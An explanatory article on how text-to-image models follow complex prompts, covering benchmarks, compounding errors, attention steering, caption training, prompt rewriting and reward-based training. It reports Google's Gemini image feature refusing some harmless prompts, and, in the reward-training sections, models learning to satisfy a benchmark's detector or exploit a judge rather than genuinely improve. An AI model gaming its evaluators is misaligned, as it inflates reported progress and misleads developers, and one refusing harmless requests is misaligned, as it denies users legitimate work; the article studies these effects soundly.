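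GenOlympiad's prompts target tasks that are difficult for current systems, so low scores on it do not mean that these systems usually fail. GPT-Image-2 met every requirement for only 10.2% of the prompts, but Hu and colleagues cite a strict score of 74.6% for the same model on GenExam, a benchmark of tasks from subjects such as history, music and biology. They also cite a pass rate of 53.7% for Nano Banana Pro on MathGen, which tests mathematical content.

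Lettering shows the same contrast within one skill. GPT-Image-2 is close to solving text rendering, but it still struggles to compose text that must also rhyme or obey rules about font size. On *UltraText Bench* (October 2026), which tests text rendering in English and Chinese, it scored 99.35 out of 100 overall, though only 83.6% of its images got full marks on all six measures. On GenOlympiad's text tasks, it met every requirement only 20.8% of the time.

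### Prompts built from simple parts

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, tests whether models can combine basic skills, without requiring calculation or knowledge of physics. It has 800 templated prompts, 100 at each length from three to ten atoms. Each prompt names one to three kinds of object from a list of 40, and the template can add any of 18 colours, materials and patterns, nine relations, and the numbers two to seven. The combinations are mostly random, but actions such as chasing apply only to pairs of animate objects. For example, one prompt asks for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

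People checked each atom in pictures for about half the prompts, or roughly 400 per model. The models drew the right objects very reliably and usually gave them the right attributes, but had trouble with counts, positions and actions. Qwen-Image, for example, got 99% of specific objects right but only 60% of their relative positions. Many attribute errors came from prompts with several objects, where the model gave a property to the wrong one.

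The earlier estimate for independent errors can be extended to every model in the study. If p is a model's atom-level accuracy, the expected share of fully correct prompts is the average over the eight lengths:

expected share = (p³ + p⁴ + … + p¹⁰) / 8

For Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, the estimated chance of getting everything right falls from 62% for prompts with three atoms to 20% for prompts with ten. The table compares each model's estimate with what people found. The last column is calculated from the first and is not from the study.

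| Model | Atoms right | Prompts fully right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 2.5% | 1% |
| SDXL | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5% | 14.0% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 14.3% | 12% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 15.3% | 11% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 16.0% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30% |
| Nano Banana | 84.4% | 31.0% | 36% |
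| Qwen-Image, expanded prompts | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38% |

The estimate is within five points of the observed figure in every row, although the models range from very weak to fairly strong. Small errors adding up therefore explain most of the gap in all of them, not only in Qwen-Image. Weaker models do slightly better than the estimate, probably because their errors cluster. For example, a picture with no cows also gets the number and material of the cows wrong, so several errors fall in one picture and leave others correct.

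Qwen-Image's lead is uncertain. With expanded prompts, Nano Banana got 32.3% of prompts fully right, and with about 400 prompts per model, a 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

#### The longest prompts

The estimate from atom-level accuracy is about right overall but too high for long prompts, so the models must do better than it predicts on short ones. For ten-atom prompts, it predicts that FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Nano Banana will get an average of about 9% fully right with the original prompts and about 14% with expanded ones. Together, the four models got almost none of the longest prompts fully right.

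Part of the reason is that long prompts contain more of the difficult atoms. "Two metal toys" has three atoms and no relation. A template with three objects can hold 11 atoms (three objects, three attributes, three numbers and two relations), so a prompt with ten atoms must contain at least two numbers and one relation. "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has two of each. Qwen-Image gets each position right 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets both positions right in a two-position prompt about 36% of the time, and it can't get the whole prompt right more often than that.

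Long prompts may also make each atom harder to draw, because more objects have to share the same space and there are more ways to put a property on the wrong one. The averages from GenEval 2 can't separate this effect from that of the larger share of difficult atoms in long prompts. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (August 2026) studied a related question in *Imag-Eval*, using 1,140 prompts that combine 8,842 rules. They conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the number of rules and on having to attach them to particular objects, and less on prompt length alone. A long description of a single mood should therefore be easier to follow than a short list of numbered, coloured objects.

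A model needs very high accuracy on individual atoms to get long prompts fully right. If its errors are independent, it must get 93.3% of atoms right to get half of its ten-atom prompts fully right, and 99% to get 90% of those prompts fully right.

#### How old these results are

All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems follow prompts much better. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026), professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10, with a separate score for alignment with the prompt. GPT-Image-2 scored highest for alignment at 8.96, followed by Nano Banana 2 (8.76) and Nano Banana Pro (8.65). The original Qwen-Image, which had led GenEval 2 five months earlier, got 3.04, and an updated version, Qwen-Image-2512, got 5.62.

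The 35.8% is therefore a poor estimate of what the best systems could do on GenEval 2 now. A rating of 8.96 out of 10 isn't a better estimate, because annotators can give a high mark to a picture with one wrong detail.

### Long prompts from real users

Prompts built from templates make errors easy to count, but few people would request the pictures they describe. Arena-T2I Hard (June 2026) uses 310 real requests that people submitted between January and March 2026. Ban and colleagues chose prompts that combine many objects, attributes, positions, counts and style instructions. The prompts cover art, 3D modelling, cartoons, photorealistic scenes, portraits and commercial design in roughly equal numbers.

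The table shows the share of checks that each of 11 commercial systems passed on these prompts and on DPG-Bench, using the same judge for both. The last two columns show each system's rank and score on the public leaderboard that supplied these prompts.

| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Place in public vote | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 0.970 | 3 | 1244 |
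| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 8 | 1170 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 4 | 1242 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 29 | 1109 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 21 | 1132 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 0.954 | 14 | 1152 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 27 | 1115 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 17 | 1148 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 22 | 1130 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 15 | 1151 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 42 | 1049 |

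These scores resemble atom-level accuracy, so they are a poor guide to how often a picture matches its whole prompt. At Nano Banana Pro's score of 0.855, a picture with 30 checks fails about four on average. If the failures were independent, less than 1% of pictures would pass all 30. The true share is probably higher because failures cluster, but the average isn't enough to calculate it. A designer who needs every detail of a 430-word brief should expect to make corrections even with the best of these systems.

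*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (August 2026) used a similar method on a smaller scale. It took 48 prompts from a public dataset, each with a reference image, and had a judge give a separate verdict on each criterion. With so few prompts, only large differences between systems are meaningful. The comparison left out prompts that a provider's content filter refused, so refusals did not count as failures.

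#### Older tests at their ceiling

Ten of the 11 systems that Ban and colleagues tested scored between 0.947 and 0.970 on DPG-Bench, a range of about two points. On Arena-T2I Hard, which has harder prompts, the same ten were spread over 25 points. Imagen 4 Ultra scored slightly higher than Recraft V4 on DPG-Bench, but its pass rate on Arena-T2I Hard's checks was 11 points lower. A developer who looked only at DPG-Bench would miss this gap.

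GenEval has the same problem. In July, *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported a GenEval score of 0.83 for both Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 klein 4B, a small open model. On GenOlympiad, however, Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 23.9% of its pictures and FLUX.2 klein 4B in 2.9%. The tie on GenEval is partly due to errors by its old detector, which became clear when people judged newer pictures.

Scores on the older tests also vary between papers. *Mage-Flow* lists Nano Banana Pro at 87.2 out of 100 on DPG-Bench, ten points below the figure from Ban and colleagues, presumably because the two papers used different judges. That gap is larger than the gaps between most of the systems in either paper. By September 2026, *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on a new open model, no longer treated GenEval or DPG-Bench as primary evidence of overall quality. It noted that rankings on both can differ widely from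 people's preferences and that small differences between scores near the maximum are hard to interpret.

### Popularity and adherence

Recraft V4 follows difficult prompts much better than Hunyuan Image 3.0, passing 18 percentage points more of the checks, but it is 14 places lower in the public vote. Places on a leaderboard exaggerate such differences. Hunyuan's lead in the vote is 42 points, which on the usual scale means that it would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Still, the vote gives little sign of the large difference in adherence.

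This is compatible with the results of GenOlympiad, whose scores correlate strongly with three public leaderboards. Its systems range from small open models to the best commercial ones, and almost any two measures of quality will give similar rankings across such a wide range. Ban and colleagues compared only leading commercial systems, which are closer together, so differences in what voters value affect the order more.

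Even on GenOlympiad there is a conspicuous exception. Nano Banana Pro has by far the highest score of any image model but is only in the middle of the three leaderboards. The preference scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*, from February 2026, agree with the voters:

| System | Overall preference | Visual quality | All requirements met on GenOlympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
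| Nano Banana 2 | 1073 | 1129 | 12.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1047 | 975 | 6.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1021 | 1043 | 23.9% |

A likely reason for this order is that the prompts behind the preference scores were easier than GenOlympiad's. If both systems can follow a prompt, Nano Banana Pro's greater ability with difficult requirements gives it no advantage, and the choice depends on other things. Visual quality alone can't explain the order, because Nano Banana Pro scored higher on it than GPT-Image-1.5 but lost on overall preference.

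Expert ratings don't separate aesthetics from alignment much either. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, at least 16 of the 18 models rank in the same order on both. Developers who improve one may usually improve the other. The annotators may also have given attractive pictures higher marks for alignment, a confusion that Kamath and colleagues tried to prevent by asking about quality separately. A checklist is less prone to this because the number of cows in a picture doesn't depend on how well the model painted them.

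## What makes pictures follow their prompts more closely?

Developers can improve prompt adherence by steering each picture while the model generates it, training the model on better captions, rewording prompts, or training the model further to raise a score. Steering needs no training but makes every picture slower to generate. Training on better captions or a score takes a lot of work, but the developer does it only once. Rewording a prompt takes one call to a language model. Most of the evidence comes from automatic scores, and some methods optimise the same kind of score that their developers then report.

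### Steering during generation

Chefer and colleagues designed Attend-and-Excite to stop Stable Diffusion from leaving out objects, by making at least one patch of the picture attend strongly to each object's word. During the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program takes the attention map Aₛ of each object word s, blurs it slightly, and computes a loss:

L = maxₛ (1 − max Aₛ)

The inner maximum is the strongest attention that any patch gives to the word, and the outer one selects the most neglected word. The program then adjusts the unfinished picture z to reduce the loss:

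z′ = z − α · ∇L

The gradient ∇L contains the rate at which the loss changes with each number in z, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The network's weights don't change.

Suppose the prompt is "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", and the strongest attention is 0.7 for "bowl" and 0.2 for "cat". Their losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so L is 0.8 and the adjustment strengthens "cat". If "cat" then overtakes "bowl", the next adjustment strengthens "bowl". Without the blurring, a single patch with strong attention could satisfy the loss even if the picture showed only a silhouette resembling part of an animal.

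An object that gets too little attention early on won't appear later, so the program repeats the adjustment until every object word's attention reaches a minimum of 0.05 at step 0, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. It raises the minimum gradually because too many adjustments can push the picture outside what the network can handle, which makes the result incoherent.

#### From Stable Diffusion to newer models

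Attend-and-Excite helped early Stable Diffusion a lot but helps newer models much less. *CCG Diffusion* tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Sana, a diffusion transformer with a language model as its text encoder. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on an extended version of T2I-CompBench, with 300 prompts per category and ten pictures per prompt.

| Model and method | Colour | Shape | Position | Counting |
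|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| with CCG Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Sana | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| with CCG Diffusion | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Attend-and-Excite raised the colour score by 0.20 on Stable Diffusion but by only 0.01 on Sana, probably because Sana leaves out fewer objects. The method did not improve object positions on Stable Diffusion, because its loss only requires strong attention to a word such as "chicken" somewhere in the picture.

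CCG Diffusion, published in October 2026, uses a grammatical analysis of the prompt to find out which words belong together, then adds losses for particular instructions. For "a chicken on the right of a suitcase", it finds the centre of the attention map for each noun and computes:

position loss = max(0, m − d) + max(0, |e| − |d|)

Here d is how far the chicken's centre lies to the right of the suitcase's, e is the vertical distance between the two centres, and m is a required margin. The loss is zero once the chicken is far enough to the right and the horizontal distance is at least as large as the vertical one. Another term discourages overlap. Removing the position loss lowered Sana's position score by 0.12, so even a model with a strong text encoder benefits from this loss.

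The method also has a loss for counting, which spreads a noun's attention over as many separate regions as the prompt asks for. Removing this loss changed Sana's counting score by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers point out that separate regions of attention don't guarantee separate objects. The tests used a small version of Sana with 0.6 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to the largest models.

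Models with joint attention still omit objects named in the prompt. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), FLUX.1-dev scored 0.81 on prompts with two objects, 0.44 with four and 0.18 with six. The paper's remedy acts on 300 of the model's 1,368 attention heads during the first half of denoising.

#### Correcting errors along the way

Attention is only an indirect sign of what a picture will show. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnchorSteer, which inspects the emerging picture instead. At every step, a vision-language model examines the current estimate of the finished picture and lists what is missing and what doesn't belong. AnchorSteer goes back one step, using the unwanted content as a negative prompt, and then repeats the step with the missing content added to the prompt. For "a horse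 and a giraffe", SDXL drew two giraffes, and AnchorSteer gradually replaced one with a horse.

AnchorSteer also prepares the starting noise. It adjusts an image until CLIP scores it as a good match for the prompt, cleans up the result with the diffusion model, and then adds noise again. The next table compares GenEval scores and running times for SDXL with several methods.

| Method | What it changes | GenEval score | Seconds per picture |
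|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL alone | Nothing | 55.9 | 3.7 |
| Attend-and-Excite | The unfinished picture | 57.4 | 14.9 |
| Zigzag | Adds noise back and removes it again | 58.5 | 8.3 |
| InitNO | The starting noise | 58.5 | 34.7 |
| DNO | The starting noise | 58.4 | 155.5 |
| AnchorSteer | The starting noise and the unfinished picture | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| Diffusion DPO | The model, by further training | 60.7 | 3.7 |

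AnchorSteer has the highest score, and about half of its gain comes from counting, which rose from 30.3% to 52.5%. It also raised the overall score of HunyuanDiT, a diffusion transformer, from 68.3 to 72.5. But it takes more than 18 times as long as ordinary sampling. In that time, SDXL alone could make 18 pictures. If each had an independent 30% chance of the right count, at least one would almost certainly be right. The chances aren't independent, because a model may fail at some prompts every time, and someone would still have to find the correct picture. Steering methods should still be compared with this simple use of the same computing time. Diffusion DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse pictures, got more than half of AnchorSteer's gain with no extra time per picture.

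Steering can also fail when the starting noise is unfavourable. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) gives examples for a prompt with a horse and a pink chair. With one noise sample, the two objects were fused, and after InitNO optimised the noise, the picture showed a pink cross between a chair and a horse. With another sample, the horse was missing both before and after optimisation.

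A slower kind of check happens after the picture is finished. In *ODC*, Kamali, Azam and colleagues (2026) compare the embeddings of the prompt and the finished picture, find words for content that strays from the prompt, remove that content from the text embeddings, and generate a second picture. This raised the CLIP score by up to 5.4%, but the method and the CLIP score both compare embeddings, so some of the increase may not reflect better adherence. A gain of 4.5% over competing methods on the complex prompts of T2I-CompBench is somewhat better evidence.

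### Better captions in training

Steering is meant to get more out of a trained model, whereas better captions change what the model learns during training. Captions from the internet often leave out colours, positions and backgrounds, so a model trained on them learns little about how words control these things.

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), the OpenAI team behind DALL-E 3, tested whether training on better captions makes image models follow prompts more closely. They trained a captioning model to write either short captions about the main subject or long ones that also describe the surroundings, style and any visible text. They then trained image models that differed only in their captions. One used the original captions, and the others used 95% synthetic captions, either short or long. The models trained on synthetic captions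 had slightly higher CLIP scores on ordinary captions, and the advantage was much clearer on long, detailed ones. DALL-E 3 itself used 95% long synthetic captions. The CLIP score is a poor test of which colour belongs to which object, so the comparison is better evidence that adherence improved in general than that attribute binding improved.

Training on accurate captions alone doesn't directly penalise a model for confusing "a red ball and a blue cube" with "a blue ball and a red cube". Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a Stable Diffusion model on wrong captions as well as right ones (*Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*). They generated pictures with FLUX.1-dev and wrote new captions describing what the pictures showed. Then they changed one detail in each caption and edited the picture to match. For pictures with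 two objects, they also wrote captions that swapped the objects' properties or gave both objects the same property.

Training adds noise to a picture and has the network remove it twice, once with the right caption and once with the wrong one. The loss falls as the network gets better than the original model with the right caption and worse than it with the wrong one. The loss also gives extra weight to the part of the picture that the edit changed. With 57,474 original and 94,502 edited pictures, this improved attribute binding on T2I-CompBench by an average of 17% and the overall result by 10%. However, the researchers' starting captions included T2I-CompBench's test set, so the gains may come partly from training on similar prompts.

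### Prompt rewriting

A model trained on long captions tends to work best with long prompts, but people often type short ones. Many systems therefore use a language model to expand the prompt before passing it to the image model. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand the prompts and had people check the pictures.

| Model | Atoms right, original prompts | Atoms right, expanded prompts | Prompts fully right, original | Prompts fully right, expanded |
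|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5% | 69.3% | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 69.7% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 80.4% | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 76.8% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 85.3% | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

Expansion nearly doubled the share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev got fully right. The increase in atom-level accuracy is enough to explain this, since independent errors at 80.4% accuracy would leave about 27% of prompts fully right. Gemini's small change could easily be due to chance. Its software may already do something similar to expansion, or it may handle short prompts well enough without it.

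These gains are good evidence that expanding prompts helps, because people judged the pictures and nobody had trained the models on their judgements. Expansion also needs little extra computation compared with steering. Many expanded prompts exceeded CLIP's token limit, which affects FLUX.1-dev and the two Stable Diffusion models, but the text beyond the limit was mostly about style.

Rewording can also make an ambiguous prompt clear. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope. CCG Diffusion takes the intended meaning as an additional input and rewrites the sentence, for example as "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl". It also guides the model's attention to link the telescope to the right child. With GPT-6 Astra judging the pictures, Sana showed the intended meaning in 64.1% of cases with the original wording and in 82.7% with the full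 method. Leaving out the rewording lowered the full method's result by 18.0 percentage points, while leaving out the attention guidance lowered it by 0.9. For a model with a language-model encoder, clearer wording can evidently help more than attention guidance.

#### Why the original prompt is the right standard

Kamath and colleagues give the image model the expanded prompt but score its picture against the original. Suppose a language model turns "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" into a description of several white bicycles and three plastic cows on a cobbled street at sunset. Scoring against the expanded prompt would hide the language model's mistake, because a picture with six bicycles could match it perfectly although the user asked for four. It would also penalise a picture that showed what the user asked for but left out the cobbled street and the sunset.

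It would also make systems hard to compare. Each company's rewriter produces different text, so each system would be tested against different requirements, and a rewriter could make the test easier by leaving out difficult ones.

#### Content the user did not ask for

Scoring a picture against the original prompt usually misses what a rewriter has added, because most checklists contain no question about it. In an example from OpenAI's documentation for its image tool, a developer asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The language model that handles the request automatically revises the prompt, giving the scarf to the otter, describing both animals as "cute and friendly", and adding a heartwarming style. The original prompt doesn't specify a style or make clear who wears the scarf, so the picture would pass a checklist made from that prompt even if the developer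 had wanted a sober illustration for a field guide.

Developers can at least find out why a picture looks as it does by reading the revised prompt in the tool's response. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends stating what to exclude, and suggests the instruction "Do not add new elements or text" for turning a sketch into a realistic picture. Such instructions depend on the system understanding negation, which many open image models handle badly.

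Additions caused a public failure at Google in February 2024, when the company suspended the Gemini app's feature for generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not show a range, which led to inaccurate historical pictures. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

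Raghavan attributes the problem to tuning but doesn't describe the mechanism, so his account doesn't establish that Google's software rewrote the prompts. The case still shows why additions to a prompt are hard to judge. "Someone walking a dog" leaves the person's ethnicity open, so varied pictures are reasonable, whereas "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, specifies it. A historical setting often implies ethnicity without naming it, so a checklist that covers only the words of the prompt could give a perfect score to a historically wrong picture.

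### Training on a reward

A model can also learn from scores on its own pictures. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which developers first used on language models. The image model makes a group of pictures for the same prompt, and a program scores each one. The program then compares every picture with the rest of its group:

advantage of picture i = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

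R is the score, or reward. If four pictures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation about 0.14, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the best picture more likely and those that led to the worst one less likely. If all the pictures had the same score, the model would learn nothing from the group.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to image models in *Flow-GRPO*. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in which the starting noise normally determines the entire picture. GRPO needs random variation to try out alternatives and to calculate how likely each step was, so they added a little noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall range of pictures the same. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training, because rough pictures were good enough for comparing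 scores. To keep the model from changing too much, they penalized differences between its predictions and those of the original model.

For counting, the reward was:

R = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

A picture with five bicycles instead of four would get a reward of 0.75, so the model could learn from near misses even though GenEval counts them as failures. For lettering, the reward depended on the number of corrections needed to reach the requested text. "OPNE" instead of "OPEN" would get 0.5 because it needs two corrections for a four-letter word.

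Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO took 5,600 training steps to reach 95%, while the later TempFlow-GRPO reached 97% in 3,800. Another method, AWM, also reached 95% and trained 8 to 24 times faster. None of these methods makes pictures slower to generate once training is over.

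#### What the GenEval gain means

The rise to 95% does not mean that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium now follows prompts better than much stronger models. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set, including versions that only reordered the objects, so the model could not have memorised them. But they generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts, using the same templates as the test, and calculated the rewards with the same detector that later scored the model.

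Part of the gain probably came from learning to satisfy the detector, which rejects many pictures that people accept. If it wrongly rejected 17% of correct pictures, as in the earlier estimate of benchmark drift, a model that followed every prompt correctly would score only about 83%. To reach 95%, the trained model must have learned to draw objects in ways that the detector rarely rejects by mistake, perhaps by keeping them separate and fully visible.

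That doesn't necessarily make the pictures worse, and much of the improvement is probably real. A detector is unlikely to find exactly four handbags with high confidence unless the picture contains something close to four handbags. On DrawBench, a varied set of prompts outside GenEval, automatic measures of image quality hardly changed. But making it easier for an old detector to detect objects doesn't by itself help users, so the 32-point increase probably overstates the gain in adherence.

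When the researchers trained on a human-preference score without the penalty for moving away from the original model, image quality did not fall, but the pictures became too similar to each other. A reward that scores one picture at a time can't detect this, because each picture may look fine by itself.

#### Adherence and visual appeal

Ban and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding something other than adherence. They trained models on 10,000 prompts from real users and scored them on 1,000 others. One reward was HPSv3, a model trained on about a million human choices between pictures. Another was the share of questions on their checklist that a picture passed, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B. For FLUX.1-dev, they also used PickScore, an older preference model. Changes in the table are relative to the score before training.

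| Model | Reward | Change in adherence | Change in preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | about −14% | +33% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Checklist | +8% | no increase |
| FLUX.1-dev | Checklist | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Checklist and PickScore, normalised separately | +10.5% | +3.5% |

The people whose choices trained HPSv3 had considered adherence as well as looks, so its result shows that training a model on a score that partly reflects adherence can still make adherence worse. Training favors any change that raises the score, and it may be easier to make a picture more attractive than to put every object in the right place.

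Adding two rewards together doesn't solve the problem if one varies much more than the other. The next table shows an invented group of three pictures. Picture C is the most attractive but ignores most of the prompt.

| Picture | Preference score | Checklist score | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.9 | −1.29 | −0.52 |
| B | 8 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
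| C | 10 | 0.3 | 1.15 | −0.19 |

If the two rewards are simply added, the preference score determines almost all of the total, and training favours C. Ban and colleagues instead put both rewards on the same scale before adding them, by subtracting each reward's group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation. Training then favours B, which is reasonably attractive and follows most of the prompt. On FLUX.1-dev, this improved adherence more than training on the checklist alone did.

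#### Better pictures or exploitation of the judge

A rising reward is weak evidence of better pictures, because the training is designed to raise it. A measure not used in training is more informative. In the HPSv3 run, the preference score rose by a third but the checklist score, which was not used in training, fell, so the model did not learn to follow prompts.

The combined run on FLUX.1-dev is harder to evaluate because both scores that rose were also used as rewards in training. Testing on new prompts rules out memorisation but not a weakness in the judge model. If the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, tends to accept a vague shape in the background as a bicycle, training could produce more vague shapes, and the checklist score would rise on new prompts too. Ban and colleagues therefore had pictures compared in pairs under a separate protocol, in which combining checklist and preference rewards gave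 the best balance of adherence and looks.

In every match-up between versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, human votes favored the same version as Gemini 3 Flash, which was not the judge used in training. This agreement also makes it less likely that the differences appear only in one judge model's ratings, but the human votes could reflect looks as well as adherence.
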